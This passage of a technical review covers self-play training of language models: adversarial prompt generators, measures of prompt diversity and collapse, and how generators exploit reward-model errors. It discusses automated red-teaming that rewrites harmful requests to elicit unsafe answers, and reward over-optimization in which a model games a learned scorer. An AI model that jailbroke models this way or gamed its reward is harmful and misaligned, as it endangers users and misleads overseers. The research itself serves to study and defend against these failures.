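$$\text{NEGap}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu) - \min_{\mu'}J(\pi,\mu')$$

Here $J$ is the value of the game, and the gap is the total the two players could gain if each changed strategy alone. Zheng and colleagues show that after $T$ rounds the gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

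The result applies to an idealized version of the algorithm. Both players start from uniform distributions, whereas the real ones start from trained language models. Each update finds the exact optimum and adjusts the probabilities of prompts and responses directly instead of the weights of a network. The KL penalties must grow with the length of the run, $T$, in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so a longer run needs smaller steps. The entropy version also requires every prompt still in use to keep a minimum probability.

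The guarantee covers the average of the strategies from all rounds, not the final pair that the practical algorithm returns. If the prompt generator wrote only prompt A in one round, only B in the next and only C in the third, the average would be spread evenly across the three prompts, even though the generator had collapsed in every round.

The bound is weak for realistic prompt lengths and vocabulary sizes because there are so many possible prompts. The prompt generator contributes the term $\sqrt{2R_{\max}^2\log|\mathcal{X}|/T}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible prompts, and $T$ is the number of rounds. For 50-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000, with rewards of at most 1, this term takes about 100,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

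The main theorem does not guarantee variety either. It treats the diversity reward as a fixed bonus for each prompt, so the payoff remains linear and a single prompt can again be a best response. The theorem does not cover the experiments, where the bonus depends on which prompts came before. Only the entropy version has both convergence and a payoff that favours a spread of prompts.

### The safety experiment and later evidence

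Zheng and colleagues tested GPO on safety with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The prompt generator began as a paraphraser and learned to rewrite harmful requests so that the solver would answer them unsafely. The two models trained in alternation, the solver for 200 steps and the prompt generator for 400. The table shows how often the solver gave an unsafe response to three sets of test prompts. The first row is for a solver trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts for the same total number of steps.

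| Training | Anthropic red-teaming set | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 10.89% | 8.28% | 24.06% |
| GPO without diversity reward | 9.27% | 7.81% | 21.88% |
| GPO with diversity reward | 4.54% | 3.44% | 14.37% |

Most of the improvement came from the diversity reward. The game alone lowered the rate on the Anthropic set by less than two percentage points, and adding the diversity reward halved the remaining rate. Without that reward, the prompt generator tended to settle on one pattern. In one published comparison, it turned two unrelated requests into nearly the same question. A GAN generator that maps different noise inputs to the same picture has the same fault.

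The rewritten Anthropic prompts scored 0.52 for diversity without the diversity reward and 0.70 with it, where higher means more varied. Some increase was expected, because training had rewarded almost the same measure. The solver's results are stronger evidence, because the prompt generator did not write the test prompts. But the responses were judged by Llama-Guard, a classifier that Zheng and colleagues name as a common source of safety rewards. If it also supplied the training reward here, the solver may partly have learned to write responses that Llama-Guard classifies as safe.

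Rewarding diversity made the generator's attacks more successful only when the solver was also learning. When the generator was trained against a fixed solver, the reward raised diversity from 0.52 to 0.88 but lowered the success rate of its prompts against three other models from 37.7 to 33.6 per cent. In GPO, where the solver also learns, the same reward raised the success rate from 45.1 to 48.6 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the fixed solver was too easy to beat for the generator to learn attacks that were both varied and strong.

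These results are from 2024, on models that are now old. Later studies support the diagnosis, although they changed the opponent instead of testing GPO's diversity reward again. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model in both roles. Its prompts were 17.8 per cent more diverse than those of a prompt generator that was trained against a fixed solver and converged on a few themes. GPO's own figures agree only in part. Without a diversity reward, a learning solver increased diversity on two of the three prompt sets, but diversity on the Anthropic set stayed at 0.52.

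OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, prompt generators trained with a single solver often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the solver was learning too. Training against many solvers with different weaknesses encouraged more varied attacks. In one run against nine fixed solvers, attacks found for one solver often failed on the others.

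The linear payoff suggests why this works and when it would not. If the prompt generator could not tell the solvers apart, it would minimize their average reward, and a single prompt would still be a best response. In GPT-Red, the generator can query the solver before it submits an attack, so it can choose a different best response for each one. The variety comes from the differences between the solvers, so if all nine shared a weakness, the generator could still produce a single kind of prompt.

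## How prompt diversity shrinks during training

A collapsed prompt generator rarely repeats itself word for word. It changes the names, numbers and settings in its questions, so someone who reads a few of them may not notice the collapse. GAN researchers had the same problem with generated images, and some addressed it by estimating how many different images a network could produce.

### The birthday-paradox test

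In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 366 possible dates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this fact into a test. Suppose a GAN generator produces $N$ different images equally often. The probability $\gamma$ that a sample of $M$ images contains at least one duplicate is roughly

$$\gamma \approx 1-\exp\left(-\frac{M^2}{2N}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{M^2}{2\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

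Generated images almost never match in every pixel, so the test is for near-duplicates. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a sample, and a person decides whether any pair is close enough to count as a duplicate. Repeating this with new samples shows how large a sample must be to contain a duplicate half the time.

For DCGAN, a standard design trained here on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a sample of about 400 images had an even chance of containing a duplicate. The formula gives $N \approx 160{,}000/1.39$, or about 115,000 different faces. Arora and Zhang simply square the sample size, which gives 160,000. By either estimate, the network produced fewer different faces than it had trained on. Samples of 640 images contained duplicates 90 per cent of the time, which implies about 89,000 faces, fairly close to the 115,000 from the smaller sample. A GAN variant that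 also learns to map images back to noise needed 1,000 images, which implies between 700,000 and a million faces. The duplicates did not match any training photograph, so the fault was collapse and not memorization. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator, the estimated number of faces grew roughly in proportion before levelling off.

The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. If one image had a probability of 10 per cent and no other image ever recurred, a sample of 20 would contain a duplicate 61 per cent of the time, and the formula would give an estimate of only about 200 images. Arora and Zhang accept this underestimate because such an imbalance is itself a fault. Their theorem for unequal probabilities contains an error. For a set of $N$ images with total probability $\rho$, it gives the exponent as $-M^2\rho/2N$. If that probability is spread evenly, two draws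 both land in the set and match with probability $\rho^2/N$, so the exponent should be $-M^2\rho^2/2N$. The difference is negligible when $\rho$ is close to 1.

The test can be used on outputs other than images, but someone has to decide when two outputs are duplicates. People largely agree on this for faces, but whether two arithmetic problems with different numbers are duplicates depends on what the prompts are for. The measures researchers use on prompts differ in what they count as duplicates.

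### Four measures for prompts

Self-BLEU is the oldest of these measures. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Self-BLEU averages the BLEU scores of each prompt against the others in its set, so a high value means repetitive wording.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. It starts from a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all $n$ items, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is

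$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to $n$, when all are unrelated. If the items form separate groups of identical members, the non-zero eigenvalues are each group's share of the items. A set of 100 prompts with 50 of one kind and 50 of another scores 2, and a set with 90 and 10 scores 1.38. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.8 also score 1.38. For prompts, the similarity usually comes from sentence embeddings.

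Averaging the dissimilarity over all pairs of prompts is simpler than computing the Vendi score, but the average changes little once a set is fairly varied. Going from 10 equally common kinds of prompt to 20 raises the average from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles.

A novelty rate is the share of new prompts that are farther than some threshold in embedding space from every prompt in earlier rounds.

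The fourth measure is learnable information, also called epiplexity. Liu and colleagues estimate it from how much a model's prediction errors shrink as it trains on the data. A set of prompts built on a single template scores low because the model learns it almost immediately.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 measures that use embeddings could correctly rank sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences by diversity. The sets differed in the number of topics, in how evenly the sentences covered them, or in how far apart the topics were. Averaged over these three kinds of difference, the rank correlation was 0.88 for the best measure, graph entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than both on all three, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. With an embedding trained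 to recognize writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic. An embedding that captures topic may be just as poor at detecting whether two problems need the same method.

### R-Zero and its repetition penalty

Most of the evidence on shrinking prompt diversity comes from one training loop. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start a prompt generator and a solver from the same base model and train them as separate networks on mathematics. No program checks the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the share $p$ of answers that match the most common one stands in for the pass rate. A well-formed question earns

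$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-2\big|p-\tfrac12\big| - \frac{|C|}{B}\Big)$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $|C|$ is the number in the same cluster. The clustering treats 1 minus the BLEU score as the distance between two questions and merges those closer than 0.5 on average. In a batch of 128, a question on which six of ten answers agree earns 0.8 for difficulty. It keeps 0.79 if its wording is unique and 0.68 if it belongs to a cluster of 16.

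After five updates, the prompt generator writes 8,000 candidate questions. The loop keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps with the most common answer as the label.

The penalty reduces the incentive to write only the best prompt, because the reward for each question falls as its cluster grows, but this effect is weak. If one template's difficulty reward is 0.2 higher than any alternative's, it can fill about a fifth of the batch before the penalty offsets that advantage. Rewordings with little overlap fall into separate clusters, so a template that appears in several wordings can fill even more of the batch. The penalty also covers only a single batch, so it doesn't penalize repeating a question that was common in the previous round.

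Even so, the penalty helped, since removing it lowered the average score of a 4-billion-parameter solver on seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.1 to 45.8. But performance still declined in later rounds. The solver scored 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the first three rounds and 46.5 after the fourth, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues first suspected the majority-vote labels, whose accuracy for the larger model fell from 71 to 42 per cent over the four rounds. But the smaller model began to decline when 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the larger one was still improving at 49 per cent, so they suggested a loss of diversity as a second cause.

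### Collapse between the first two rounds

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tracked diversity in this loop for five rounds, with base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its version of the loop differs from the original in two ways that could affect the result. The solver learns from the prompt generator's stated answer instead of the majority answer, and the prompt generator's batch size is 16 instead of 128, so the repetition penalty has fewer questions to compare.

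Almost all of the change came between rounds 1 and 2, after which the prompt generator's entropy, the Vendi score and the learnable information hardly moved. A quantity labelled mean difficulty rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger. It appears to be the share of solver answers that agree, in which case higher values mean easier questions. The questions support this reading. The instructions ask for competition mathematics, but by round 5 the larger model was writing problems that asked, for example, how many batches of 60 cookies are needed to make 60 cookies.

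Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, so a researcher who relied on it would have seen no collapse. Dineen and colleagues describe this as a failure of surface metrics, but the novelty rate, which uses embeddings to compare meanings instead of words, was just as flat and didn't reveal the collapse either.

The paper's counts fit poorly with its explanation of the collapse, which is that the prompt generator finds a few templates that satisfy its reward. In the last round, only 6.4 per cent of the larger model's questions had agreement between 0.3 and 0.7, the range that earns any reward. The generator kept writing the templates even though they were failing to earn the reward. This may be because GRPO compares only four questions at a time. If 6.4 per cent of questions earn a reward, about three in four groups have no rewarded question. All advantages in those groups are zero, so most of the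 batch provides no signal for updating the prompt generator.

### Vocabulary dropout

The remedy that Dineen and colleagues propose restricts which tokens the prompt generator can use, and leaves the reward alone.

1. Before each batch, every token in the vocabulary stays available with probability $\alpha$, for instance 0.75. Tokens that the output format requires, such as the tags around the question, are always available.
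2. While the prompt generator writes, the other tokens have a probability of exactly zero, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.
3. The GRPO update then uses probabilities over the full vocabulary, so training still affects every token.
4. The next batch gets a new random selection.
5. The same masking applies when the trained prompt generator writes the solver's questions. The solver itself always has the full vocabulary.

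At $\alpha = 0.75$, a fixed phrase of ten different unprotected tokens is available in only about 6 per cent of batches. The prompt generator can work around any one missing token, but it can't converge on a phrase that will always be available. A masked token stays unavailable however large the reward, whereas training can gradually overcome a penalty if the reward is large enough.

Dineen and colleagues compared the method with two existing techniques for slowing the loss of entropy. Entropy falls fastest when training reinforces tokens that are already likely, so both techniques target tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the 0.2 per cent of tokens where this covariance is highest. Clip-Cov leaves a small random share of the high-covariance tokens out of the gradient. The researchers applied both techniques only to the prompt generator.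 The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five rounds, from three runs each.

| Prompt generator | 4B solver | 8B solver |
|---|---|---|
| No training of either role | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary loop | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| Dropout, 85% of tokens kept | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Dropout, 75% kept | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| 75% kept, only while training the generator | 37.4 | 41.8 |
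| 75% kept, only while writing the solver's questions | 37.8 | 42.2 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger mask gave the best result, 4.4 points above the ordinary loop. About 3.7 of those points come from three competition tests with a total of only 100 questions, and on one of these the ordinary loop's score had a standard error of 7.7 points. The gain on OlympiadBench, from 23.1 with the ordinary loop to 27.7 with the stronger mask, is more reliable because that test has 910 questions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the solver scored lower with the stronger mask than with no mask.

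Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make a model's output more varied, but it failed. At a temperature of 1.5 or above, the prompt generator could not fill a batch with valid questions and answers, and the loop broke down in the first round. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step, including those that break the format. A mask removes some good tokens but does not change the relative probabilities of the rest.

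The entropy methods raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average score by about two points but barely changed the questions. Length, range of numbers and two other features stayed within 2 per cent of their values in the ordinary loop. Dropout made the questions longer and gave them more distinct numbers. It also roughly halved Self-BLEU, raised learnable information by about 35 per cent and raised the Vendi score by about 15 effective question types.

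Most of that last gain was present from the start. For the larger model, the Vendi score after round 1 was already 51.1 with dropout and 40.0 without. When Dineen and colleagues pooled the questions from all five rounds, the scores were 57.2 with dropout and 42.2 without, so the four later rounds added only about six and two effective question types, respectively. Masking only during question writing gave 52.9 in round 1, so much of the extra variety comes directly from the restriction on word choice rather than from what the prompt generator has learned.

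Some of the variety in a set of questions may come from mistakes, so a more varied set isn't necessarily better. GPT-4.1-mini solved every question in the range used for training and compared its answer with the stated one.

| | In range | Stated answer correct | Extra Vendi score from dropout, correct questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary loop | 946 | 275 | – |
| 4B, 75% kept | 1,222 | 269 | 7.1 |
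| 8B, ordinary loop | 510 | 163 | – |
| 8B, 75% kept | 1,408 | 325 | 2.8 |

These counts suggest why the result reversed. With the mask, the larger model wrote twice as many correct questions. The smaller model wrote no more correct questions and nearly 300 more wrong ones, and its solver trained on all of them. The smaller model's correct questions were more varied, by 7.1 effective types, but its solver still did worse. For the larger model, whose solver improved most, the gap in variety shrinks from about 15 to 2.8 when wrong questions are excluded.

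To test the questions separately from the rest of the loop, Dineen and colleagues took the questions that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote in round 5, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion model on each method's set. The model trained on the dropout questions averaged 41.3 on seven tests, against 38.2 for the ordinary loop, 39.4 for KL-Cov and 37.5 for Clip-Cov. A small model can therefore benefit from questions written under the strong mask, even though it could not write good questions under that mask itself. But when an 8-billion prompt generator wrote for a 4-billion solver within the loop, dropout with the weaker mask lowered the average from 38.8 to 37.4. Dineen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in difficulty between models of unequal size.

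### Remembering old questions and comparing skills

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) also starts from R-Zero, and found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while other measures of repetition rose. The paper calls this a diversity illusion and gives two causes. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the prompt generator can return to questions from earlier rounds without penalty. It also compares wording, so two differently worded questions count as different even if they require the same skill.

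One of their examples of the second cause is a pair of questions about painting houses in a row so that neighbours differ. The first has ten houses and three colours, and the second has 20 houses and ten colours, and mentions a mayor. The same formula gives both answers, $3 \times 2^9$ and $10 \times 9^{19}$. Their other examples are less convincing, because R-Zero would put the two questions in each pair in the same cluster if they occurred in the same batch. Two ways of asking how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart have a BLEU score of about 0.63, using R-Zero's own rule for splitting words. Two divisibility problems that differ only in their numbers score about 0.7. The letter questions also came from different rounds, so they illustrate the first cause rather than the second.

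R-Diverse has a remedy for each. A memory bank keeps the embeddings of all earlier questions that passed the difficulty filter, and a new question $q$ pays a penalty of

$$\tfrac12\big[\text{max similarity}-0.5\big]_+ + \tfrac12\big[\text{mean similarity}-0.25\big]_+$$

where the brackets turn negative values into zero. The first term penalizes closeness to any single earlier question, and the second penalizes closeness to the bank as a whole. A question with a maximum similarity of 0.9 and a mean of 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the 0.5 that the most rewarding difficulty earns in this version. The memory also supplies 30 per cent of the solver's training questions, so that the solver does not forget earlier skills as the questions change.

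The second remedy compares questions by their solution method instead of their wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function, moving the numbers into the arguments and replacing names such as "apples" with letters. A second model turns the function into an embedding, and both penalties use these embeddings to measure similarity. The two house-painting problems then become nearly the same program.

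| Average on seven mathematics tests | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, R-Zero | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4B, R-Diverse | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8B, R-Zero | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8B, R-Diverse | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse improved in every round at both sizes, whereas the smaller R-Zero model ended close to its untrained score of 42.6. Either remedy alone prevented most of this fall. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of skills. R-Diverse's smooth rise is less certain than it looks, because a single small test can shift the average noticeably. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, the smaller R-Diverse model's score went from 2.2 in round 2 to 16.0 in round 4, which is enough to raise a seven-test average by two points. R-Zero's scores also don't always fall so steeply. In the five-round runs of Dineen and colleagues, the ordinary loop still ended well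 above the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, although their set-up and tests were different.

GPT-4o judged how many new questions duplicated one of their three closest predecessors. The share rose from 71 to 84 per cent for R-Zero and fell from 59 to 53 per cent for R-Diverse. These levels are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to favour that verdict when in doubt. Some of R-Zero's rise may also come from the memory growing each round, which gives a new question more predecessors to resemble even if the prompt generator has not changed. R-Diverse's share fell despite this, which makes its improvement more credible. Li and colleagues also report less repetition for R-Diverse as measured by the average pairwise similarity of program embeddings, but this is weak evidence because training penalized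 similarity in those same embeddings.

### Entropy with a trained and a frozen prompt generator

Entropy takes less compute to track than any of these measures, because it can be calculated from the model's own token probabilities. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tracked it in Absolute Zero, where one model both writes and solves programming tasks. Entropy fell during training in both the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on solving tasks, and not on writing them, its entropy stayed higher. They suggest that training both roles puts twice the optimization pressure on the shared model. This experiment can't establish whether narrower prompts cause the extra drop in entropy, since fewer updates of any kind might also have kept entropy higher.

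When Chae and colleagues separated the roles, entropy was always higher for writing tasks than for solving them. Some gap would be expected even without training, because a task can begin in many valid ways, while the next line of a solution often has few sensible options. The higher entropy therefore doesn't show that the prompts stayed diverse. Replacing the reward with one that peaks at a pass rate of 50 per cent, as R-Zero's does, had little effect on entropy and lowered accuracy by 2 per cent.

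Higher entropy does not by itself produce a better solver. Dineen and colleagues also trained a single model on school mathematics without a prompt generator, and its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10. With a mask that kept 95 per cent of tokens, the model's final entropy was 3.8 times as high, but its average score on seven tests was slightly lower, at 37.8 instead of 38.3.

### Which measures a narrow prompt generator can satisfy

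Prompts that teach the solver little can score well on any of these measures, though more easily on some than on others.

| Measure | How narrow prompts can still score well |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | Varied names, numbers and phrasing |
| Self-BLEU, or a BLEU penalty within the batch | The same problem in a new story, or last round's problems again |
| Vendi score on sentence embeddings | The same method applied to many topics |
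| Novelty against earlier rounds | One new template per round, repeated thousands of times |
| Learnable information in the question text | Stories with rich regularities that don't affect the solution |
| Similarity of solution programs, with a memory | Irrelevant extra steps, or faulty questions that translate into unusual programs |

The first two measures offer almost no protection, because a language model can reword a question without lowering its reward. The Vendi score is harder to satisfy, but with ordinary embeddings it mainly measures subject matter, so a question about a bakery and one about a farm can count as different even if they require the same sum. Comparing solution programs comes closest to measuring what the solver has to learn. But the coding model is instructed to guess the intended logic of a flawed question, so a question with no valid answer can count as a new skill.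 Added steps can also make a problem artificially complex, which filters should handle.

The risk is greatest when a measure is part of the reward. R-Zero rewarded low overlap in wording and achieved it, but its questions increasingly repeated the same skills. Dineen and colleagues only monitored the Vendi score, so training did not push the prompt generator to inflate it, but it would if a later system added the score to the reward. A test that trains a fresh solver on verified questions is harder to pass with superficial variety, because it measures what the questions teach. But it requires a training run for each set of questions and a stronger model to check the answers, so it takes too much compute to serve as a reward for individual prompts.

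## Prompts that concentrate on the reward model's errors

A varied set of prompts is of little use if the answers to them are scored wrongly. When a program checks the answers, a low score means a wrong answer. A reward model also gives low scores to some good answers and high scores to some bad ones, and a prompt generator trained on those scores can earn reward by finding the prompts where this happens. A reward-model weak spot is a region of prompts where the scores don't match the quality of the answers. How strongly a training loop moves towards weak spots depends on how it computes the prompt generator's reward.

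### What a reward for low scores selects

Write the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the response and $e$ is the error. Let $Q(x)$ and $E(x)$ be the averages of the two over the solver's answers to $x$. A prompt generator that earns reward for low average scores looks for prompts where $Q(x)+E(x)$ is small, whether the answers are poor or only underrated.

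Suppose $Q$ and $E$ vary independently across prompts, both with normal distributions, and with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$. If a prompt scores $d$ below the average, the part of this shortfall that comes from error is, on average,

$$d\cdot\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

With $\sigma_Q = 1$ and $\sigma_E = 0.5$, error accounts for 20 per cent of the shortfall, so the prompt generator mostly finds real weaknesses. As the solver practises on those prompts and improves, the differences in true quality shrink, but a fixed reward model's errors stay the same. Once $\sigma_Q$ has fallen to 0.25, error accounts for 80 per cent of the shortfall. The quality differences may not shrink this far in practice, because the prompt generator can also look for requests that no solver could answer well.

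The harm to the solver depends on which answers the error affects. If the reward model marks down all answers to a prompt by the same amount, the solver's update doesn't change, and the loop only wastes time on a prompt that may already be easy. But if the model marks down only the good answers, the solver can learn to prefer worse ones. Suppose a short, correct answer deserves 0.9 but scores 0.3, while a padded answer deserves 0.5 and scores 0.5. The prompt generator earns a high reward for this prompt, and the solver learns to pad its answers.

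In the safety game of Zheng and colleagues, a classifier scores each response by estimating how likely it is to be safe. The prompt generator therefore gains when the classifier mistakes a harmless response for an unsafe one. A classifier also judged the attacks in their experiments, so the reported success rates may include such mistakes.

### What a reward for a wide gap selects

Other loops measure the gap between the best and worst scores among answers to the same prompt. A wide gap suggests that the solver sometimes succeeds and so has something to learn. Ye and colleagues choose prompts by a measure of this kind. Subtracting one score from another removes any error the answers share, but errors that differ between answers remain and can make the gap wide even when the answers are equally good.

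Suppose six answers to a prompt are equally good, so the solver has nothing to learn from the prompt. If the reward model's errors on the answers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is still 2.53.

Another prompt might have three good answers and three bad ones, with a true difference of 1 between good and bad and errors with a standard deviation of only 0.2. The highest score almost always goes to the good answer with the most positive error, and the lowest to the bad answer with the most negative error. The highest of three draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gap is $1 + 2 \times 0.85 \times 0.2 \approx 1.34$. The useless prompt's expected gap is almost twice as large. It would still be larger if the errors on the useless prompt had any standard deviation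 above about 0.53, roughly half the real difference between a good and a bad answer.

Sampling more answers makes the problem worse, because the highest and lowest scores become more extreme.

| Answers per prompt | Expected gap, all equally good, error 1 | Expected gap, half good and half bad, error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.57 |

Scoring the same answers again would not help either, because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors come from features such as length or layout that vary between equally good answers. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent. In the six-answer example, the useless prompt still leads by 1.27 to 1.17 with four models and falls just behind with five. Reward models trained on similar data share some of their errors, so a real loop would need more models.

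GRPO gives the useless prompt as much influence as the useful one, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. True quality accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in scores on the useful prompt but none on the useless one, where the solver learns whichever features the reward model scores highly.

J-Zero uses both kinds of selection: it rewards low scores, then filters tasks by the standard deviation of the solver's scores. In the six-answer example, that standard deviation is about 0.95 for the useless prompt and 0.58 for the useful one. Chu and colleagues justify the filter with a theorem that the variance of a task's rewards sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on it. Improvement in the theorem means higher reward. When a program does the scoring, higher reward means more correct answers, but with a learned judge it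 may only mean higher scores.

Their filter also applies the logistic function to every score before measuring the spread, so the result depends on the overall level of a prompt's scores. A gap between raw scores avoids this problem. Raw scores of 0 and 1 become 0.50 and 0.73, whereas raw scores of 4 and 5 become 0.98 and 0.99, so the second prompt appears to have almost no spread even though the raw difference is the same. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, so an arbitrary offset can decide whether a task reaches the solver.

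### Frozen and retrained scorers

GAN training has a built-in way to correct errors of this kind. Suppose the discriminator mistakenly gives a certain sort of blurred image a 0.9 probability of being real. The GAN generator will produce more such images, and the discriminator will then be trained to classify them as generated. If they become nine times as common among generated images as among real ones, the optimal discriminator gives them a probability of 0.1. The error is corrected because the GAN generator exploits it so much. A frozen discriminator would keep giving these images 0.9 however many it received.

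In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe Atari experiments in which researchers fully trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues therefore favour collecting human feedback while the agent trains, so that people can correct a loophole once the agent starts to use it. They call it one of the biggest open questions whether better reward models can prevent such exploits in practice.

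By 2023, researchers had shown the same pattern in language models, where it is called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the language model's gold score first rose and then fell. The prompts in that work were fixed, so only the answers could move towards the reward model's errors. A prompt generator is a second model trained on the same flawed scores, so the prompts can move towards the errors too.

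The solver gains from answers that the reward model overrates. If the prompt generator is rewarded for low scores, it gains from prompts whose answers the reward model underrates. Retraining the reward model on overrated answers doesn't necessarily correct its scores for underrated ones. Pairwise training also can't correct an error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, because the error cancels in every comparison.

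Chu and colleagues ran the closest test of frozen against retrained scorers in a loop that writes its own prompts. Their version with a fixed judge levelled off after three iterations, which they attribute to the solver's answers becoming so good that the judge could no longer tell better from worse. Another possible cause, given the calculations above, is that a filter for widely spread scores mainly selects error once the true differences are small. Consistent with this, an outside model agreed less and less often that the solver's answers were better than the prompt generator's, though Chu and colleagues attribute that to a shrinking difference in quality. They didn't test whether the selected tasks were ones that the judge scored inaccurately.

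Both kinds of label that they used to retrain the judge contributed to the result.

| Version of J-Zero, 4 billion parameters | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Only solver against prompt generator | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Only assembled answer against single go | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Both kinds of label | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The labels that favour answers assembled from subtasks were the more useful of the two, even though the outside model disagreed with most of them in the first three iterations.

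### A loss shared by discriminators and reward models

Retraining a reward model against the solver's latest answers makes it much more like a discriminator, and one GAN variant already uses the same loss. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, replaced the question of whether a sample is real with the question of which of two samples is more realistic. The critic gives a real sample $x_r$ and a generated sample $x_f$ the scores $C(x_r)$ and $C(x_f)$, and minimizes

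$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x_r)-C(x_f)\big)$$

The GAN generator minimizes the critic's loss with the real and generated samples swapped. If we replace the real sample with a preferred response and the generated sample with a rejected one, the critic's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

The change affects how much the critic learns from real data. In an ordinary GAN, a real sample's influence on the critic's update is proportional to $1-\sigma(C(x_r))$, which is close to zero when the sample's score is high. If a real image scores 5 and a generated one 4, the real image has a weight of 0.007 and the generated one 0.98, so the critic learns almost entirely from the generated image. With the relativistic loss, both images have a weight of 0.27. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that relativistic GANs trained more stably and could produce plausible images of 256 by 256 pixels from only 2,011 training pictures,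 which a standard GAN could not do.

The two uses of the loss differ in where the labels come from. A discriminator's labels show which sample is real and are always correct, while a reward model's labels show which response people prefer. Two methods for language models combine these by labeling a human-written answer as preferred over a generated one. This provides unlimited comparisons without further annotation, but the label is wrong whenever the generated answer is better.

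*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which starts from a set of prompts with human-written responses. Each iteration has three parts.

1. The model from the previous iteration, $p_t$, writes its own response $y'$ to every prompt.
2. A scoring function $f$ trains with the logistic loss to rate the human response $y$ above $y'$.
3. The model trains to score highly under $f$, with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from $p_t$. The best solution gives each response the probability $p_t(y|x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$, suitably rescaled.

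SPIN merges the last two parts by allowing only scoring functions of the form $f = \lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, where $p_\theta$ is the new model. The best scoring function of this form then already contains the model that maximizes it, and training needs only one loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the human response as preferred, the model's own response as rejected, and the previous model as the reference. The scorer cannot become outdated, because it trains on new responses in every iteration. As with a GAN, training ideally ends with a model whose outputs match the distribution of the real data, which here are human responses. SPIN raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.94 to 6.78 without any preference data.

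*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) alternates between training the language model and a separate reward model, one epoch each. The language model's training raises its average score, while the reward model's training widens the gap between the average scores of human-written "golden" responses and the latest generated ones. This resembles the Wasserstein GAN, whose critic also maximizes a gap in average scores, except that nothing limits how steeply the reward model's scores may change.

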